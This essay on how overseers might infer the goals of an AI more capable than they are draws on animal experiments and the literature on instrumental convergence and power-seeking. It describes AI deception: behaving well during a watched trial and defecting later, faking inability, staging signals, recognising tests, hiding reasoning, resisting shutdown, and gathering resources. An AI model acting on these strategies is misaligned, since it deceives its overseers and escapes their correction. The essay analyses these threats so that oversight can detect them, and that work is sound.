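Final outcomes remain the most readable cue when the actor plans much better than the observer. The novice who noticed that the chess program was playing for draws didn't need to understand any of its moves. Lacking the actor's concepts is a more serious problem, because an observer can't count outcomes it doesn't recognise, as with the ants and the anteater farms.

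A patient actor can also wait until nobody is watching to pursue its goal. Suppose an AI could gain one unit a day of what it wants, and its overseers watch it closely for 100 days and then trust it for 1,000. If it behaves well throughout the trial, it gives up 100 of a possible 1,100 units, or about 9 per cent. If it acts on its goal on the first day and the overseers shut it down, it loses nearly everything. An AI that can plan that far ahead would therefore pass the trial whatever it wanted. A longer trial would mean giving up more, but the AI would still gain by waiting as long as it expected the overseers to stop watching eventually.

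*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes the same danger. An AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi might find that cooperating with people is its best strategy. If it later expected to calculate more digits by destroying those people, it would stop cooperating at once.

Behaving well only while someone is watching doesn't take great intelligence. Benz-Schwarzburg and colleagues describe an experiment in which owners told their dogs not to take some sausage. The dogs lay still longest while their owners watched them, and became less patient when their owners read a book, watched television or left the room.

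### Cues that an actor can stage

To recognize persistence, an observer only has to notice that the actor keeps reaching the same outcome. A very capable actor may give few chances to see this, because it can foresee and avoid obstacles, but the observer can put new ones in its way. To fake persistence, the actor has to put real effort into a decoy goal, but almost none of that effort is wasted if the decoy also serves its real goal, as making money often would.

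Failures are easier to fake. In the unwilling–unable tests, the experimenter who fumbled the food did so on purpose. If the apes and dogs inferred that she was trying to feed them, they were wrong. Researchers usually take these tests as evidence that animals can read intentions, but the tests also suggest that a stronger actor can convincingly fake inability. AI models have already fooled some black-box auditors this way.

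A capability gap weakens efficient movement more than any other cue to an actor's goal, as the corridor example showed. An actor that knows what the observer has missed can also choose a route that looks efficient for a different goal from its real one.

An observer needs much less understanding of the actor's plan to use signals addressed to it, and dogs are good at using them. But a false signal is no harder to send than a true one, and a stronger actor is better at choosing a signal the observer will believe. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* points out that an AI with a realistic model of human psychology could guess what its operators expect to see and arrange for them to see it.

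In several of these cases, observers learned the most by changing the situation. Moving the coin in CoinRun, rather than studying how the agent ran, showed researchers what it was doing. The observer doesn't need to plan as well as the actor, but does need to suspect the right alternative goal and think of a change that would expose it. If the actor recognises the change as a test, it may show the observer only what it wants them to see.

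### Resources and survival

Some things are useful for so many purposes that pursuing them reveals little about an actor's final goal. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", or tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a chess-playing robot, which will resist being switched off because it couldn't then play chess. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and take resources, because these help it play more chess. A robot with almost any other goal would have similar reasons to do these things.

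Bostrom argues that many intelligent agents will probably pursue survival, unchanged final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources, because these would make success more likely for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent needn't feel any urge towards these things. Bostrom compares them to filing a tax return, which people do because not filing would get in the way of much else they want. An infant who understood that its parent was filing taxes would still know very little about what the parent wanted from life.

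Bostrom argues that convergence makes a superintelligence more predictable. We might foresee that it will gather resources, though not how, even if we know almost nothing about its final goals. The prediction is also more reliable for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to see what would help them.

The same convergence makes resource-seeking poor evidence of a final goal. Under Bayes' rule, behaviour that is equally likely under every goal leaves the probability of each goal unchanged. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an AI wants only to finish a small errand, and a 10 per cent chance of each of five open-ended goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible. The AI then starts buying large amounts of computing power. Assume it would do this 2 per cent of the time if it wanted only to finish the errand, and 80 per cent of the time under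 each of the other goals.

The probability of the errand falls to about 2 per cent, and that of each of the five open-ended goals rises to about 20 per cent. The overseer has learned that the AI probably has an open-ended goal and understands what computing power is good for. But the five goals are still equally likely, and seeing the AI buy even more computing power won't help the overseer tell them apart.

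How much an actor accumulates, and for how long, may be a clue to the scale of its goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) observes that a system whose only goal is to fetch coffee needs to survive only until it has done so, while a broader goal gives a system reasons to survive for much longer. But this inference can fail. Bostrom points out that an agent whose goal was to have exactly 32 paperclips might keep gathering resources so that it could keep recounting the paperclips, if it had nothing better to do and the extra checks had no downside.

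### A theorem about power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the idea a mathematical form. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of situations, each with its own reward, and always acts in the best possible way for its reward function. They define the power of a situation s as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

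Power(s) = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, where γ sets how much less later rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward.

Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off for good receives the same reward forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to one other place and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

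The theorem counts reward functions. Suppose an agent can end up in one of three states (switched off, in a kitchen or in a garden) and is rewarded only for its final state. We can assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to these states in six ways. Being switched off is best in two of them, and staying on is best in the other four. If there were 100 possible final states instead of three, being switched off would be best in only 1 per cent of the assignments.

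Turner and colleagues prove a general version. If the options that follow one action include a copy of all the options that follow another, then for any reward function, at least as many arrangements of its rewards favour the first action as favour the second.

The proof requires an agent that acts optimally and an environment with the right symmetries. The result about avoiding shutdown also assumes that the agent can never leave the shutdown state. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* reports that later work extended the results to some non-optimal agents and to agents that learn goals of their own. But Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They also note that designers don't choose rewards at random, since they usually try to specify good ones.

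The counting argument also suggests that an observer can learn much more about an agent's goal from seeing it give up power than from seeing it seek power. In the example with 100 places, seeing an agent stay on rules out only one candidate for its favourite place, while seeing it let people switch it off, when it could easily have stopped them, rules out 99. Outside the model, though, an AI might accept being switched off because its developers trained it to, or because it didn't expect resistance to work.

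### Whether most goals really call for power

Critics object that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives the example of becoming a billionaire, which would help most people achieve their goals but would take more time than it is worth. A superintelligent agent that wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would likewise waste time by stopping to gather resources.

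Gallow imagines a superintelligence with randomly selected desires and asks which choices it would be more likely than chance to make. Gallow finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its desires unchanged, and having more choices later, but no general bias towards survival or gathering resources. The bias towards keeping its desires is disputed, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that convergence arguments also need an account of what it means to promote a goal.

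In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) challenges arguments based on counting reward functions. Suppose we replace the switched-off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most arrangements of the rewards favour going there. Then either we can make a dangerous AI harmless by telling it about Dreamland, or the number of available states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

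Thorstad also argues that what an agent would do if its rewards were rearranged is little guide to what it will actually do. If someone would much rather help an old lady across the road than rob her, that isn't luck, because their upbringing made the reverse preference unlikely. This is a good objection to treating all arrangements of rewards as equally probable, at least when training works reasonably well.

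Some of Thorstad's evidence that training works is weaker. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research if it were a superintelligence trying to cure cancer quickly. It answered no and gave good moral reasons. The answer shows that GPT-4o could identify what people would object to, but it was also a signal addressed to the observer, and a model with bad goals could have sent it just as easily.

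An observer could infer an AI's goal more easily if the critics were right. Power-seeking reveals little about an actor's final goal if nearly every goal calls for it, but it narrows the possibilities considerably if only a few do.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the convergence thesis but shows that there is no single kind of power that every agent wants more of. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and must choose between two devices. A veto removes one outcome that the agent chooses and makes the other nine equally likely. A booster raises one outcome that the agent chooses to a 25 per cent chance and leaves each of the others at about 8 per cent. An agent that only wants to avoid one disastrous outcome prefers the veto, which rules it out. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the booster, which gives that outcome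 a 25 per cent chance, compared with about 11 per cent under the veto.

An observer could therefore learn something from the kind of power an actor seeks. An actor that chooses the veto is probably protecting itself against the outcome it removes. But Tarsney also finds that convergence is most predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it chose. Both of these agents would want such power, so the observer could no longer tell them apart by the power they sought.

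### What the animal experiments leave out

The animal experiments show that an observer can form useful expectations about what a much more intelligent actor will do. But the experiments took place under conditions that people overseeing AI can't count on.

Animals and people have similar bodies, live in the same surroundings and need many of the same things. An ape that sees a person reach for a banana already knows that bananas are good to eat. Even with these similarities, Sarah the chimpanzee seems to have judged a man's strength by her own, and larger differences between observer and actor could cause many more errors of this kind. Bostrom argues that even an intelligent alien would probably care about things like food, injury and offspring, because it too would have evolved, whereas an AI needn't care about any of them.

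Even among mammals, the same expression can mean different things. Benz-Schwarzburg and colleagues point out that dogs bare their teeth in aggression, while people show theirs when they laugh. Pet dogs have to learn this, and they have years of daily contact with the same people to help them. An overseer may have much less time to get to know an AI model before a new one replaces it, and what they learned may not apply to the new model.

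Breeding is another advantage that overseers lack. People may have bred dogs to respond to human signals, but no similar selection has made people better at understanding AI. This difference matters less if, as a rival hypothesis holds, breeding mainly made dogs less afraid of people. Apes passed several tests without such breeding, so not every kind of success requires it.

Most of the experimenters weren't trying to hide their goals. They reached for toys in plain view, pointed at what they wanted and repeated the action. When they did pretend, as in the unwilling–unable tests, the animals seem to have believed them. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect a weaker observer to detect a stronger actor's deception.

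The goals in the animal cases were also simple and immediate, so the animals' successes are weak evidence that people could infer goals that an AI pursues over months or that involve concepts people lack. The animals' failures don't carry over directly either, because people have language, mathematics and written records, and can plan an investigation.

### What an overseer can do that a dog can't

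Overseers can run the same AI again from the same starting point and change one thing. If an AI randomly does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, then 3,000 runs have about a 95 per cent chance of showing it at least once. A dog that saw its owner in a similar situation once a day would need more than eight years to make as many observations, and both would have changed by then. Overseers can also compare the runs directly, as the monitors in Xu's study did, though none of this helps if the AI recognises every test.

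Overseers can also look inside the AI. Bellot and colleagues show that even partial knowledge of the causes in an AI's model of the world helps narrow down what it might do in a new environment. In their medical example, it would help to know that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery among patients who share some measured trait. If inspection could supply such knowledge, overseers would learn something they may not learn from watching the AI's choices. So far, white-box tools have helped auditors only in some cases. Arbital warns that an AI that understands its programmers may have an incentive to hide its reasoning from them.

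People can also influence how an AI is trained, whereas a dog has no influence over how its owner was raised. Bostrom notes that if designers can reliably give an AI the goal they intend, we can predict something about its behaviour before it exists. Thorstad argues that training in a wider range of situations leaves fewer ways for a goal to go wrong, which fits the results when researchers varied the coin's position in CoinRun.

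Training can also destroy the evidence that overseers rely on. If developers penalise an AI for every visible sign of a bad goal, it may keep the goal but stop showing it, much as the AuditBench models learned not to confess. Keeping some tests out of training is safer, because the AI then has no chance to learn how to pass them.

Overseers can also use other AI systems to make up for abilities they lack. But they may not know the helper's goals either, and if it had similar training to the AI under investigation, it may share the same fault. They can ask the helper to suggest possible goals and situations that would distinguish between those goals, then run the tests themselves rather than trust its verdict. A dishonest helper could still leave out the test that would reveal the AI's actual goal, so it would be worth asking several helpers from different developers.
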